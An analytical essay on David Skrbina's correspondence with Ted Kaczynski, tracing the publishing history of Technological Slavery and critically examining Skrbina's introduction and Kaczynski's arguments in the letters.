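# David Skrbina's Correspondence with Ted Kaczynski and the Book Technological Slavery

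## How the letters began and became a book

Theodore John Kaczynski (1942–2023), known as the Unabomber, was an American mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 in a series of bombings between 1978 and 1995. The FBI coined the nickname because his early targets were universities and airlines. Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16, took a doctorate at the University of Michigan and taught for two years at Berkeley before settling on a plot of land near Lincoln, Montana. On September 19, 1995, after he threatened further bombings, the *Washington Post* published his essay "Industrial Society and Its Future", which is about 35,000 words long and usually called the manifesto. His brother David recognised the style and ideas and went to the FBI, and agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998. Hewitt (2023) writes in *Theodore Kaczynski* that he did so to avoid the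 death penalty. Kaczynski (2008) writes in *The Road to Revolution* that he did so because his lawyers were going to present him as insane and the judge would not let him replace them or represent himself. He died in federal custody in June 2023.

In the manifesto, Kaczynski argues that the Industrial Revolution has been a disaster for humanity and that no reform can stop modern technology from taking away people's dignity and freedom. He therefore wants a revolution against the technological system, meaning modern technology and the organisations and economy that depend on it. Much of his argument rests on what he calls the power process, a supposed human need to have goals, work towards them and reach at least some. He thinks industrial society meets most material needs with little serious effort, so people turn instead to surrogate activities, which they pursue only to have a goal. He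 also believes in technological autonomy, the thesis that nobody controls the long-run development of technology or its effects on society, even though people can decide what to do with a particular machine at a particular time.

David Skrbina, born in 1960, taught philosophy at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, where he created the university's first course in the philosophy of technology. He also works on the philosophy of mind and has written a book on panpsychism, the view that everything has something like a mind.

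### The letters and the idea of a book

In November 2003 Skrbina wrote to Kaczynski at the supermax prison in Florence, Colorado, with questions about the case against technology. He wanted "to challenge him on his views, to press him". Kaczynski answered, often at length. *Technological Slavery* (Kaczynski, 2022) contains extracts from nine of his letters to Skrbina, dated from January 2, 2004 to July 10, 2005.

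Those nine are a small part of the exchange. In the introduction to Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* (2010), the first American edition, Skrbina mentions a couple of hundred pages of correspondence over more than six years. By 2012, when the *Chronicle of Higher Education* published Jeffrey R. Young's profile *The Unabomber's Pen Pal*, the two men had exchanged more than 150 letters. The published letters give Kaczynski's side of roughly the first eighteen months.

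The book seems to have been Skrbina's idea. According to the Los Angeles Times' *More tidings from the Unabomber*, he persuaded Kaczynski to combine their correspondence with newer essays and a corrected text of the manifesto. Kaczynski's foreword fits this account, since he thanks Skrbina there for questions and arguments that pushed him to write down ideas he had been considering for years. The foreword is dated March 21, 2007, in a later reprint, and Kaczynski signed his account of the court case, which closes the main text of the first edition, on May 4 of that year. The collection must have been close to finished by that spring, less than two years after the last of the printed letters.

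### Two publishers

Éditions Xenia, of Vevey in Switzerland, published the book in 2008 as *The Road to Revolution*, in an English edition of 400 copies and also in French. Patrick Barriot, a French army doctor, was a go-between along with Skrbina. In the foreword Kaczynski thanks Barriot "above all" and says the book could not have appeared without his help. The publisher credits Barriot and Skrbina with helping to make the book possible, and each wrote an afterword. Barriot's presented Kaczynski's violence as self-defence against a threatening system. The American edition, published two years later, omitted Barriot's afterword and the sentence thanking him.

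That edition came from Feral House, a small press in Port Townsend, Washington, whose owner, Adam Parfrey, specialised in subjects that other publishers avoided, such as Satanism and serial killers. The Los Angeles Times reported that Skrbina initiated contact with Parfrey about the writings. Parfrey told Steven Heller, in the *Print* magazine interview *Adam Parfrey*, that Feral House got the English-language rights through Xenia and was in touch with Kaczynski and Skrbina for corrections and further material. The book appeared in June 2010 under a new title, *Technological Slavery*. Parfrey printed 3,000 copies, according to the Peninsula Daily News' *Unabomber's book finds publisher in Port Townsend*. He considered this cautious, though it was more than seven times Xenia's English run.

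Unusual Books' blog post *Technological Slavery* (2013) gives a different account of how Feral House became involved. In it, a Los Angeles bookseller who also worked for the press recalls getting a letter from Kaczynski in 2005 and suggesting that he try Feral House. The two accounts could both be true, since Kaczynski may have known of Feral House for years before Skrbina wrote to Parfrey. But the post was written eight years after the letter and doesn't quote it, and the book went to a Swiss publisher first. I would not put much weight on the post against the newspaper's account.

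### What "editing" meant

The books do not name Skrbina as editor, although in ordinary speech he might be called one. He proposed the book, helped to compile it, approached a publisher, passed on corrections and wrote an essay for it. The 2008 title page lists him only as the writer of an afterword. The 2010 edition credits him with the introduction and gives him the copyright to it, while Kaczynski holds the copyright to the rest. The 2022 edition names Kaczynski as author and lists no editor. The publisher's blurb for the 2010 book, which survives on a bookseller's page, Firestorm's *Technological Slavery*, describes Skrbina as the writer of the introduction. His speaker's biography in SXSW's *What Can We Learn from the Unabomber?* (2013) lists him as the editor of *Confronting Technology*, a 2009 college reader, but does not mention *Technological Slavery*.

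Kaczynski kept control of the text. Parfrey told the Peninsula Daily News that Kaczynski gave strict instructions, above all that there should be no typographical errors, and that Feral House edited the writings "only slightly". In his introduction, Skrbina calls the book the first "comprehensive and unedited" collection of Kaczynski's writings. "Unedited" is fair if it means that nobody censored Kaczynski, but neither adjective is literally true. Kaczynski says in the foreword that he corrected the manifesto's spelling and punctuation, and that the book does not include some ideas he considers important.

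Kaczynski was a harsh critic of his own book. He opens the foreword by saying he is "deeply dissatisfied" with it, because he had wanted an organised exposition of connected ideas rather than a collection of separate writings. In an author's note of December 2009 he added that the Xenia edition was "riddled with errors, most of which were not my fault". One of them is in Skrbina's essay, where the 2008 text has the genus *Homo* emerging in the "American savannahs". Feral House printed "African". Kaczynski disliked the new title. He had no say over the cover or the advertising, and expected to find the advertising offensive. Feral House's cover shows an FBI replica of one of his bombs. He wrote that he consented to all this because he thought it important to make the corrected text available.

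Kaczynski's assurances about accuracy also need some care. In the foreword, as printed in 2008, he says that this version of the manifesto differs from his manuscript only in trivial ways. Ten years after writing that, he called the 2010 edition the first reasonably accurate published version, so by his later account the Swiss edition was not reasonably accurate. He also came to describe the original *Technological Slavery* as hastily thrown together, with inadequate editing and proofreading, whereas Skrbina had praised the book as unedited.

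### Why the hurry

Kaczynski gives two reasons in the foreword for publishing before he was ready. The first was a legal fight over his papers, which took up the time he would otherwise have spent rewriting. The United States Attorney for the Eastern District of California had proposed to collect the originals and every copy of everything he had written, including papers already in libraries, and to give them to his victims through what Kaczynski calls a fictitious sale. The second was a set of rules proposed by the Federal Bureau of Prisons that would have let wardens cut off almost all communication between the outside world and prisoners they classed as terrorists.

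Both proposals were real, and Kaczynski cites the court documents and the pages of the *Federal Register*. He describes the first in his own terms, putting the word "victims" in quotation marks. According to the Los Angeles Times, the victims were waiting in 2010 for an auction of his property, including tens of thousands of pages that agents had seized from his cabin. A court had ordered that the proceeds go to them. In a preface of April 2017, Kaczynski reports that the proposed mail rules were quietly dropped under the Obama administration and that his communications stayed open. He then argues again that he has to publish quickly and cannot rewrite the whole book, this time because the new administration might revive the rules.

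### The money

Kaczynski took nothing from any of these editions, according to their publishers. Éditions Xenia promised on the cover of *The Road to Revolution* (2008) to donate the royalties to the Red Cross. For the 2010 edition, the Los Angeles Times reported that neither Kaczynski nor Skrbina would get any money. Parfrey said he would give 10 percent of any profits to the American Red Cross, which he considered an acceptable royalty rate, and put the rest back into his company. The charity would therefore receive nothing if the book only covered its costs, and Parfrey remarked that hardly anyone makes much money in publishing. The Peninsula Daily News reported that Kaczynski could receive no royalties because of the "Son of Sam" law, the usual name for laws that stop criminals from profiting from their crimes. The 2022 edition states that Kaczynski receives no remuneration and does not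 name a charity on its copyright page.

### What changed between editions

Fitch & Madison, an Arizona publisher, took over the book for its third edition. A trade catalogue, Fitch & Madison's *Technological Slavery* (2019), lists that edition at 355 pages. A fourth edition followed in 2022. Kaczynski had decided to split the material into two volumes, mainly to get the most important arguments into print sooner, and the first volume is a different book from the one Skrbina introduced.

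| | 2008, Xenia | 2010, Feral House | 2022, Fitch & Madison, volume one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto and its postscript | Yes | Yes | Yes, with many more notes |
| "The System's Neatest Trick" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Letters to Skrbina | Yes | Yes | Yes, revised |
| Letters to other recipients | Yes | Yes | Yes, one of them cut |
| Five further essays, on primitive life, revolution and tactics | Yes | Yes | No |
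| Interview and account of the court case | Yes | Yes | No |
| Skrbina's essay | Afterword | Introduction | No |
| Barriot's essay | Afterword | No | No |
| New material | | Author's note, "Afterthoughts" | Letter on the motives of scientists, eight appendices |

Only the letters to Skrbina grew in importance. They take up more pages than the manifesto in every edition, and Kaczynski now calls them the book's most important section after the manifesto. Six of the eight new appendices relate to them.

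Kaczynski also rewrote the letters. In the 2017 preface he says that he altered their text somewhat more than that of the manifesto. For example, he had told Skrbina that labour violence in the early twentieth century pushed the American government into reforms. In the "Afterthoughts" of 2010 he admits that he made this claim from memory and that his later reading had made him doubt it. He dropped the afterthought from the Fitch & Madison edition, explaining that changes to the letters had made it unnecessary. The 2010 text is therefore the safer source for what he told Skrbina in 2004 and 2005.

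The foreword changed too, although Fitch & Madison present it as the preface to the first two editions. In the 2008 and 2010 versions, Kaczynski wanted members of his proposed movement to be ready for practical action and not to rule out its most extreme forms in advance. The 2022 version keeps the call for practical action but omits the mention of extreme forms. The epigraph changed similarly. The first two editions open with the verse from Luke about selling one's garment to buy a sword, which Barriot took as raising the question of violence from the first page. The 2022 edition instead uses a line from *Julius Caesar* about being a bondman, which suits the title that Kaczynski had originally disliked.

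Skrbina's essay, "A Revolutionary for Our Times", is no longer in the first volume, and Kaczynski gives no reason in his preface. It had probably been dropped by 2019, because he doesn't list it among the contents of the third edition or the significant changes for the fourth. A quarrel seems unlikely, since he thanks Skrbina in the same preface for tracing the source of a quotation from Einstein. The essay survives in two versions, the afterword of 2008 and the longer introduction of 2010. For the introduction, Skrbina added passages on mobile phones, the Internet and computers in schools, along with newer studies to support his case that people are badly adapted to the technology around them.

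## What Skrbina's introduction accepts

Skrbina (2010) spends about the first third of his introduction, *A Revolutionary for Our Times*, arguing in his own voice that people cannot live well with advanced technology, without mentioning Kaczynski. He then summarises Kaczynski's case in five steps, defends reading it, and places Kaczynski in a long line of critics of technology.

### The mismatch argument

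Skrbina begins with the mismatch argument: people evolved to live with simple tools, so a high-technology society harms them. A philosophy course outline from the College of Charleston, *David Skrbina, Introduction to Kaczynski's Technological Slavery*, traces the argument to the ecologist Paul Shepard, whom Skrbina does not mention.

Skrbina writes that the genus *Homo* emerged some 2 million years ago. For nearly all that time, people wandered in groups of 50 or fewer. They had fire for perhaps half of it and stone-tipped spears only for the last 100,000 years. He says he will not idealise this life, which was hard and sometimes cruel. But he thinks human bodies and minds are still suited to it, which makes it "impossible" for people to thrive in a high-tech world.

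To show how recent the change is, he compares humanity to a man of 50. People have lived on farms and in villages and cities for about 10,000 years, or 0.5% of the 2 million, which is equivalent to three months of the man's life. Skrbina then imagines a 50-year-old hunter-gatherer from sub-Saharan Africa whose guides give him one month on a farm, one in a village and one in cities. On the last day, which represents about 110 years, he sees jet aircraft, computers and nuclear weapons for the first time. The guides then give him a suit, a few dollars and a small house in the suburbs, and assure him that he will adapt. Skrbina says humanity as a whole is no better off than this man.

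The comparison conveys the speed of the change well, but it isn't evidence of harm. The hunter-gatherer struggles because he has 50 years of habits to unlearn, and a child born in Detroit has none. Skrbina anticipates this objection and answers that people who grow up with technology only think they can adapt, since their "physical and mental selves are really locked in the past". He needs to prove that claim, and the three months don't help. The Charleston outline adds the worry that a natural state need not be a good one, since conditions that helped our ancestors have children may not have made them happy.

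### The evidence of harm

So the argument depends on the list of harms that follows. Cars kill more than 40,000 Americans and about 1.3 million people worldwide every year. Skrbina adds obesity, depression, factory-farmed meat, Internet addiction, extinctions and climate change, and concludes that advanced technology creates or enables literally every major problem facing humanity. He also says that technology is, for all practical purposes, beyond our rational control, which is close to Kaczynski's idea that technology is autonomous.

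Some of this, such as the road deaths, needs little defence, but other items are much weaker. Skrbina cites a survey of 69,000 North Americans in which 51% were "technological pessimists", and infers a widespread and deep-seated feeling that something is wrong. By his own definition, though, the pessimists include people who are merely indifferent to technology.

His claims about mobile phones have not held up well. He writes that phones increase the risk of brain cancer, relying on a 2007 study and a newspaper report of it. In the study, people who had used a phone for over ten years were twice as likely to get a malignant tumour on the side of the head where they held it. He mentions that other studies dispute such findings, but says it is "clear" that the radiation does at least some harm.

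The World Health Organization has since commissioned a review of the human evidence. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024) drew on 63 articles with participants from 22 countries. Phone users had 1.01 times the risk of glioma, a type of brain cancer, that other people had (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.13), and the risk did not rise with years of use or hours of calls. The reviewers concluded, with moderate certainty, that phones probably do not cause brain tumours. They left out findings about the side of the head because some studies found a higher risk on the side where people said they held the phone, but a lower risk on the other side and no higher risk overall. Phones are unlikely to protect the other side of the brain, so the pattern suggests faulty recall.

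Other human data show similar results. *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* reports that rates of most brain tumours in the United States stayed stable from 2000 to 2021, while phone subscriptions rose to 361 million. Pappas's *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* (2026) describes a 2024 study of more than 250,000 people that found no added risk.

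The animal evidence is more contested. *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (Mevissen et al., 2025) reported high-certainty evidence of more gliomas and heart tumours in exposed animals, but warned that extrapolating the risk is difficult without knowing the mechanism. Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA, where Karipidis works, objected that the review relied on just two studies with serious flaws. *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025), a critique of the WHO reviews, argues that they give no assurance of safety. Skrbina's suspicion was reasonable in 2010. A year later the WHO's cancer agency classified this radiation as possibly carcinogenic, and its advisers want the question re-examined. But "clear" was too strong a word in 2010, and the human evidence since then has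 weighed against his claim.

He makes a different kind of mistake about schools. He calls an American government study of 16 leading classroom products, covering more than 9,400 students in 132 schools, "the death blow to the pro-tech lobby" because it showed no increase in test scores. The figures are right. In *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products*, Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned teachers within each school to use a product or not, and found no statistically significant difference in their students' scores after a year. But teachers in the control group could keep using any other technology they had. The study therefore compared particular reading and mathematics programs with ordinary teaching, which might include other software, and Dynarski and colleagues say their findings do not support conclusions about educational technology beyond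 that setting.

A second report, *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, 2009), came out early in 2009, before Skrbina published his expanded introduction. It examined ten of the products individually. LeapTrack, a fourth-grade reading program, had a significant positive effect, and the other nine did not. This is weak evidence that the software works, since ten such tests would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time even if no product had any effect. Skrbina could fairly have cited these results against buying the products, but they don't support the mismatch argument, which is about harm to children.

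The larger weakness in the catalogue is that Skrbina counts hardly any benefits. The manifesto does better, because Kaczynski concedes in its first paragraph that the Industrial Revolution greatly increased life expectancy in the "advanced" countries. Skrbina mentions modern health care only as a cause, with modern agriculture, of the "exploding" world population.

### The five steps

Skrbina condenses Kaczynski's case into five steps:

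1. Human beings evolved under primitive, low-tech conditions, and this is their natural state.
2. Present technological society is radically different from that state and puts unprecedented stress on people and on nature.
3. The stress is bad now and will get much worse, until the system completely manipulates people and moulds them to its needs. This would be undignified, dehumanising and disastrous for nature.
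4. No repair or reform of the technological system can avoid this future.
5. Therefore people must bring the system to an end.

Skrbina clearly accepts steps 1 and 2, since he argues for the mismatch and its harms himself. But he presents the whole sequence as Kaczynski's, and comments briefly that "the logic is sound." In logic, a sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. Skrbina immediately invites challenges to the premises, so he presumably means only that the conclusion follows.

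Step 5 does not follow from steps 1 to 4. Suppose a doctor shows that a patient's illness is getting worse and that no medicine will cure it. She has not yet shown that she should operate, because the operation may be impossible or may kill the patient sooner. Likewise, the argument needs at least two more premises, namely that people can end the system and that ending it would do less harm than letting it continue.

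Kaczynski argues for the premise about harm elsewhere in the book. "A lesser disaster now will avert a greater one later," he writes in the foreword. He gives a fuller version at the start of the manifesto. If the system is going to break down, he argues, it had better do so soon, because the bigger it grows, the more disastrous the breakdown will be. If it survives, it may eventually achieve a low level of suffering, but only by permanently turning people into "engineered products and mere cogs in the social machine".

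This argument is better than the summary, and it shows where the disagreement lies. A reader who thinks the system will survive has to judge whether a collapse now, with all its deaths, would be less bad than a lasting society with little suffering and no freedom, a judgment hidden in the five steps. Skrbina's remark about population suggests how much harm a collapse might do, since billions of people now depend on the agriculture and medicine he has in mind. He doesn't estimate what would happen to them.

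He does list some doubts, each beginning with "perhaps". God may have created humans 6,000 years ago, which would contradict step 1. Modern technology may be our natural state, which would contradict step 2. The stresses may not get worse, contrary to step 3, and reform may be possible, contrary to step 4. Revolution may also be justified but futile. None of the five steps states that a revolution could succeed, so Skrbina comes close to admitting that a premise is missing when he raises this doubt. He doesn't resolve any of these doubts in the introduction, saying only that the book will touch on them all.

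### Three reasons for ignoring Kaczynski

Skrbina complains that hardly anyone discussed these arguments even at the height of the trial. He considers three excuses for this, the most serious being that discussing a murderer's ideas dignifies him.

Skrbina does not dispute the crimes. He writes that the plea bargain obliges us to accept that Kaczynski delivered the fatal bombs. He calls the crimes "reprehensible" and says that Kaczynski is "rightly punished" with a life sentence. He also writes, "His tactics were deplorable, and I for one do not endorse such actions."

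The biographical passage is softer. Drawing on one of Kaczynski's letters, Skrbina recounts how recreationists and the Forest Service pressed in on the Montana homestead until a peaceful life was no longer possible. He calls this "a kind of war" and says Kaczynski "began to defend himself". He dates the first bombing to a few years later and does not call the bombings self-defence, but he repeats Kaczynski's view of events without questioning it. The bombs killed a computer shop owner, an advertising executive and the president of a forestry association, in California and New Jersey, rather than trespassers. Skrbina also gives the year of the conviction as 1996, when Kaczynski was arrested, instead of 1998.

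Skrbina defends publishing Kaczynski mainly on grounds of free speech. He says prisoners may express their views and even publish books, as long as they don't profit, and nobody need fear secret plans because prison staff read all of Kaczynski's mail. He points to a 2005 television documentary about Mark David Chapman, who killed John Lennon. It was broadcast despite protests, even though Skrbina thinks it offered only voyeurism, whereas Kaczynski has ideas. He adds that being in a maximum-security prison doesn't make a person's arguments weaker.

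That last point is right, and it answers anyone who thinks the crimes refute the manifesto. But a right to speak does not oblige anyone to listen. A harder objection is that Kaczynski got his first mass readership by threatening to kill more people, so answering his arguments may reward that method, even if they deserve an answer on their merits. Skrbina mentions that publication was Kaczynski's main demand but does not discuss what meeting it might encourage.

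The next excuse is that we have no choice but to live with technology, unless we want to live in a cave. Skrbina replies that people who have no choice have no freedom, so on this view "Kaczynski has won". This reply is hasty, because someone who cannot abandon the whole system may still have many choices within it. It also counts against step 5, because if technological society really is irrevocable, nobody can carry out Kaczynski's remedy, even if his diagnosis is right.

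In his other reply, Skrbina says that humans have always used tools, so a life without technology is impossible and the question is what level to choose. If the "cave" means a simple, low-tech life, then "yes, this is precisely what we need". He points out that the ancient Greeks and the people of the Renaissance achieved great things without electricity or plumbing. But the Greeks farmed and built cities. On the scale of his 50-year-old man, they lived about three weeks ago, well within the three months that were supposed to be too sudden a change. Skrbina needs to say whether settled life is already a mismatch before he can say what level of technology people should accept.

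The remaining excuse is the habit of discussing Kaczynski's mind, childhood and trial while leaving out his ideas. Skrbina says that *Time*'s cover story after the arrest contained nothing on the substance of Kaczynski's thinking. He comments on Kaczynski's mental state only in a note. A government-appointed psychologist had diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, but Skrbina, who says he is no psychologist, had seen no sign of any mental illness in the letters. He adds that two prison psychologists called the diagnosis "ridiculous" and "wildly improbable". Those comments are weak evidence because they reached him through Kaczynski, who had fought his own lawyers to avoid being presented as insane.

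### Sale's review

Kirkpatrick Sale, a historian of the Luddites, disappointed Skrbina more than any other critic. Skrbina calls Sale's 1995 review of the manifesto in the *Nation* "largely inane" and says Sale spent his time on trivial matters such as the author's "wooden" style and lack of originality.

This is unfair to at least part of it. In the extract that the *Nation* reprinted in *April 3, 1996* (2015), Sale agrees that reform is insufficient and that revolution may be necessary, which is more or less step 4 and half of step 5. But he can't work out what kind of revolution the author wants. The manifesto describes a change that may involve no violence, then recommends strategies that sound violent. Sale finds the first part peculiar coming from a man who has been killing people for that change. His objection is substantial and has a basis in the manifesto. In the fourth paragraph,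 the author writes that the revolution may or may not be violent and may be sudden or take decades, and that "We can't predict any of that."

### A long line of critics

Skrbina admits that many of Kaczynski's themes are old, but thinks this strengthens the case. He starts with Lao Tzu, who linked sharp tools to benighted states, and Plato, who feared that writing would weaken memory. He then cites Rousseau, Thoreau and Samuel Butler, the English writer who in 1863 called for "war to the death" against machines. The most important for Kaczynski is the French thinker Jacques Ellul, whose *The Technological Society* (1954) portrays technology as a force that drives itself, invades every part of life and undermines freedom.

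Skrbina finds Kaczynski distinctive in five respects. Kaczynski treats technology itself as the root cause of our most pressing problems, and he gives the highest value to human dignity and autonomy. He calls explicitly for revolution, which Skrbina believes no earlier critic had done. Skrbina also finds that he is careful and scholarly with his sources and avoids hyperbole. Finally, Skrbina considers him practical because he has specific plans for the transition to a world after technology.

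The claim about revolution is hard to reconcile with the Butler quotation, or with Skrbina's remark that Marcuse and Illich called for "virtual revolution" in the 1960s and 70s. Kaczynski makes a narrower claim in the foreword, that he knows of no conventionally published writer who has explicitly recognised collapse as the only way out. The praise for his scholarship also needs qualifying, because in the "Afterthoughts" he withdrew his claim about labour violence.

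### Unforeseen consequences

Some people accept the pains of technology in exchange for its gains. Near the end of the introduction, Skrbina says this would be fine if the pains were predictable and manageable, if they were fairly distributed, and if the gains were real improvements. Kaczynski argues that all three assumptions are false, and Skrbina agrees ("rightly I think").

He supports this with examples of inventors who could not have known what their work would lead to. Henry Ford did not foresee urban sprawl or global warming, and the makers of aerosol propellants did not know that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. These examples show that people often fail to predict what a technology will do. Step 4 makes the stronger claim that they cannot repair the damage afterwards. Chlorofluorocarbons are a poor example of this, because governments agreed to restrict them in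 the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later phased them out.

Skrbina does not state step 5 as his own conclusion. He asks whether the technological system contains "the seeds of its own destruction" and says that this "may be our only hope". He then asks what people can do now, before the crisis is obvious to everyone and it is too late, but does not answer.

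## What Skrbina questioned in the letters, and Kaczynski's answers

The chapter of letters contains only Kaczynski's side of the exchange. He often quotes Skrbina, so some objections appear in Skrbina's own words. But Kaczynski chose the quotations, and where he doesn't quote Skrbina, readers have to infer the questions from his answers. He also refers to a letter of May 19, 2004 that is not in the chapter.

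Some of the objections came from an unnamed colleague of Skrbina's, and Kaczynski often answers the two men together. After suggesting that the word "revolution" might put people off, Skrbina adds, "Or so my colleague suggests." The letters are therefore better evidence of the objections Kaczynski faced than of Skrbina's own views.

### Population and propaganda

By August 2004 Skrbina had proposed reducing the human population as an "ancillary approach". In his view, population growth "seems to drive the whole technoindustrial process forward at an accelerating rate". Kaczynski replied that the effort would fail and would do nothing against the system even if it succeeded.

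He expected failure because he thought the American group Zero Population Growth had achieved nothing and even China had had very limited success. But birth rates can fall fast. China's fertility fell from about six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three in 1980, and American fertility dropped below replacement level in the early 1970s, although China used coercion and campaigners may deserve little credit for the American decline.

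Kaczynski is more convincing when he argues that a smaller population would not slow technological development. He says economic growth in rich countries probably comes more from each person consuming more than from extra people, and that large organisations pay for research because they compete for power. He doubts that scientists would stop developing supercomputers if the population started to decline. Japan's population has been falling since about 2010, and its scientists have not stopped. Kaczynski also argues that overcrowding makes people aggressive, so he sees a drawback in a smaller population: it would relieve tensions that a revolution needs.

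Skrbina had also suggested that "Propaganda can be opposed by counter-propaganda." Kaczynski answered that nobody could beat the system in a head-on contest without billions of dollars. But three weeks later he wrote that a movement must appeal to feelings, including people's love of wild nature and their wish to belong, as well as to reason. So he objected to competing in the mass media rather than to emotional persuasion. If Skrbina meant organised persuasion in general, their views were close.

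### Many roads or one

Skrbina ended a letter by saying that there are "many roads to revolution". Kaczynski wasn't sure what he meant, but replied that a movement needs unity and a clear doctrine. His first example was Christianity, which demanded exclusive devotion and outlasted rival Roman cults that let people belong to several at once. His second was the small Bolshevik party, which in 1917 prevailed over the Social Revolutionaries, who took in anyone vaguely in favour of revolution.

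Kaczynski picked these examples by their outcome and doesn't count the many strict sects and small, disciplined parties that have disappeared. The Social Revolutionaries also won the most votes in the election of November 1917, and the Bolsheviks then closed the elected assembly by force. This shows that a disciplined minority can seize power, but not that it can use that power to get the society it wants. Kaczynski himself says that the Bolsheviks created a society very different from the one they intended. That matters less to him than to most people, because all he wants from a revolution is the end of the present system.

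### Steam engines and hunter-gatherers

Skrbina thought a "positive social vision" was necessary, and Kaczynski agreed. They differed over what it should contain.

Skrbina asked which tools would survive. In the manifesto, Kaczynski separates small-scale technology, which a small community can use without outside help, from technology that depends on large organisations. Skrbina asked whether a primitive steam engine would count as small-scale, and Kaczynski replied that it probably would not. The early Newcomen engines burned so much fuel that they were uneconomical where coal was expensive. A village would struggle to build a steam engine, and muscle power would probably be more efficient once the work of gathering firewood and making oil was counted.

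Kaczynski's answer is sensible, but it leaves room for a lot of technology. He says he doesn't particularly consider small-scale technology acceptable, only inevitable, since nobody could stop people from working steel, building water-wheels or ploughing. He expects people to farm wherever soil and climate allow, because he thinks no ideology could make them go hungry when they could grow food.

Kaczynski takes nomadic hunter-gatherers as his ideal. He argues that a revolutionary movement needs an extreme goal, and that people who want to save museums and libraries will be tempted to compromise. He also thinks most people would prefer hunting and gathering to ploughing and threshing, often under a landlord. But he dismisses as "a lot of nonsense" the idea that hunter-gatherers worked three hours a day and treated men and women as equals.

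The ideal is therefore a way to motivate revolutionaries rather than a forecast. Kaczynski expects farming in most places after a collapse, and he acknowledges that farming societies before industry often had slavery or serfdom, epidemics and famine. For a reader deciding whether to support him, the relevant comparison is between modern life and a peasant's. In January 2005 he says one could make a strong case that medieval peasants had more of the freedom that really counts, but he refers Skrbina to other letters for the argument.

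Skrbina objected that such an ideal would attract very few people, though he suggested that it might draw "the most committed activists". Kaczynski adopted that suggestion as his reply. In 2005 Skrbina complained that Kaczynski undervalued art, music, literature and religion and "virtually" advocated throwing them away. Kaczynski answered that the loss of much art would be a consequence of the system's fall, not a goal. He added that ordinary people in many primitive societies take a larger part in art, and gave the example of the Mbuti of central Africa, who all joined in song and dance.

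He then told a story about a monkey that reaches into a bottle for a peanut. It can't pull its closed fist back through the neck, and a hunter catches it because it won't let go. Likewise, he argued, people who cling to their culture will lose it anyway when machines replace them or technology changes them beyond recognition. This argument works only if that outcome is certain. Someone willing to give up the libraries to save humanity could still refuse if the danger were only a guess.

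### The power process and the helpless animals

In August 2004 Kaczynski gave two main reasons for discussing the power process. The concept helps explain the psychology of the people he calls leftists, and people are easier to rouse against a present evil than a future one. These reasons make the idea sound like a recruiting tool, but in his letter of October 12 he tries to show that it describes a real biological need.

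As evidence, Kaczynski cites from memory the psychologist Martin Seligman's book *Helplessness*. An experimenter repeatedly hurts an animal, for example with electric shocks, and blocks its attempts to escape. The animal becomes frustrated and eventually gives up. Later it won't try to escape even when it easily could, a condition called learned helplessness. Successful efforts can reverse the condition, and earlier experience of overcoming obstacles gives some protection against it.

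Kaczynski infers that animals and people need to make purposeful efforts that succeed, which requires some control over events. They also need autonomy, because someone who works under another person's orders is pursuing that person's goals. These are the parts of the power process, and he concludes that people who lack them are more prone to depression. He therefore says that the manifesto's definition of freedom "is not arbitrary but is based on biological needs".

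Kaczynski admits the "inconvenient fact" that some people seem to need no autonomy at all. He suggests that they may adopt other people's goals as their own, need only physical and routine work, or have learned to be helpless at making decisions. The last explanation would let him keep his theory by treating contented people as damaged, so it needs independent evidence.

Kaczynski wrote that pigeons that worked for their food resisted helplessness better, and that wild rats struggled longer than laboratory rats. In an appendix to the 2022 edition, he reports that he reread Seligman and found his own statements about both experiments incorrect, though he stands by the rest.

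A bigger problem is that the experiments, as Kaczynski describes them, show the harm of having no control over pain. They don't show that people need control over matters of survival, or that a hobby cannot meet the need. Kaczynski has to show this because he regards surrogate activities as relatively insignificant. He also quotes Seligman on captive mice that turned the lights down whenever experimenters turned them up, and vice versa. Since the mice reversed both changes, they can hardly have cared much about the brightness, so they seem to have wanted control even over something trivial, which counts against his view.

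In the appendix, Kaczynski discusses Seligman's 1992 claims that technology had given many people more control over their lives and that depression had increased tenfold in two generations. Seligman blamed a lack of "meaning", or attachment to something larger than oneself. Kaczynski calls this explanation wildly speculative and argues that control protects people from depression only if it concerns important things and takes serious effort. That would explain why depression rose even as people gained control, but he supports it with only a few pages of Seligman's book.

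### Why things get worse

Skrbina had asked for a "core reason" why things are getting worse, and Kaczynski gave two in the same letter. One is a version of the mismatch argument that Skrbina later used in his introduction. Kaczynski says the most important mismatch is the loss of the power process. He argues that modern people may choose any religion, fly to Timbuktu or have their noses reshaped, because these choices normally have no important practical consequences. But employers and officials regulate their work, and large organisations decide whether there will be a war.

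His other reason is that nobody can reliably predict what a technology will do. Early humans also made mistakes, but they did little damage because their powers were small. As technology becomes more powerful, its unforeseen effects become more serious. This is a good argument for caution, and it applies to revolution as well. Bringing down a system that feeds billions of people would be about as powerful an act as anyone could attempt, and Kaczynski had told Skrbina in August that it would be impossible to control conditions after a revolution.

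The colleague replied that life had always been bad and that people could expect only to stay "one step ahead of death". In November Kaczynski answered that this was "just fine", as long as people made the effort freely and usually succeeded. He quoted travellers who had found fur trappers and Arctic hunters cheerful despite hunger and danger, and contrasted these reports with modern figures for anxiety, depression and suicide. He conceded that almost all his evidence about earlier peoples was anecdotal. He also said that good mental health would not settle the matter, because a house-dog kept in perfect health is still a pet. Surveys cannot resolve that objection, since it depends on how much a person values independence.

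### The land bridge

Kaczynski believes that "objective" factors, rather than human intentions, normally determine the large-scale course of history. His example is the settlement of the Americas. With hunting bands in eastern Siberia, good land in Alaska and a land bridge between them, he says, some band was bound to cross sooner or later. Each band made its own choice, but the outcome did not depend on any one band. The people who crossed wanted a patch of good land and had no idea that they were settling two continents.

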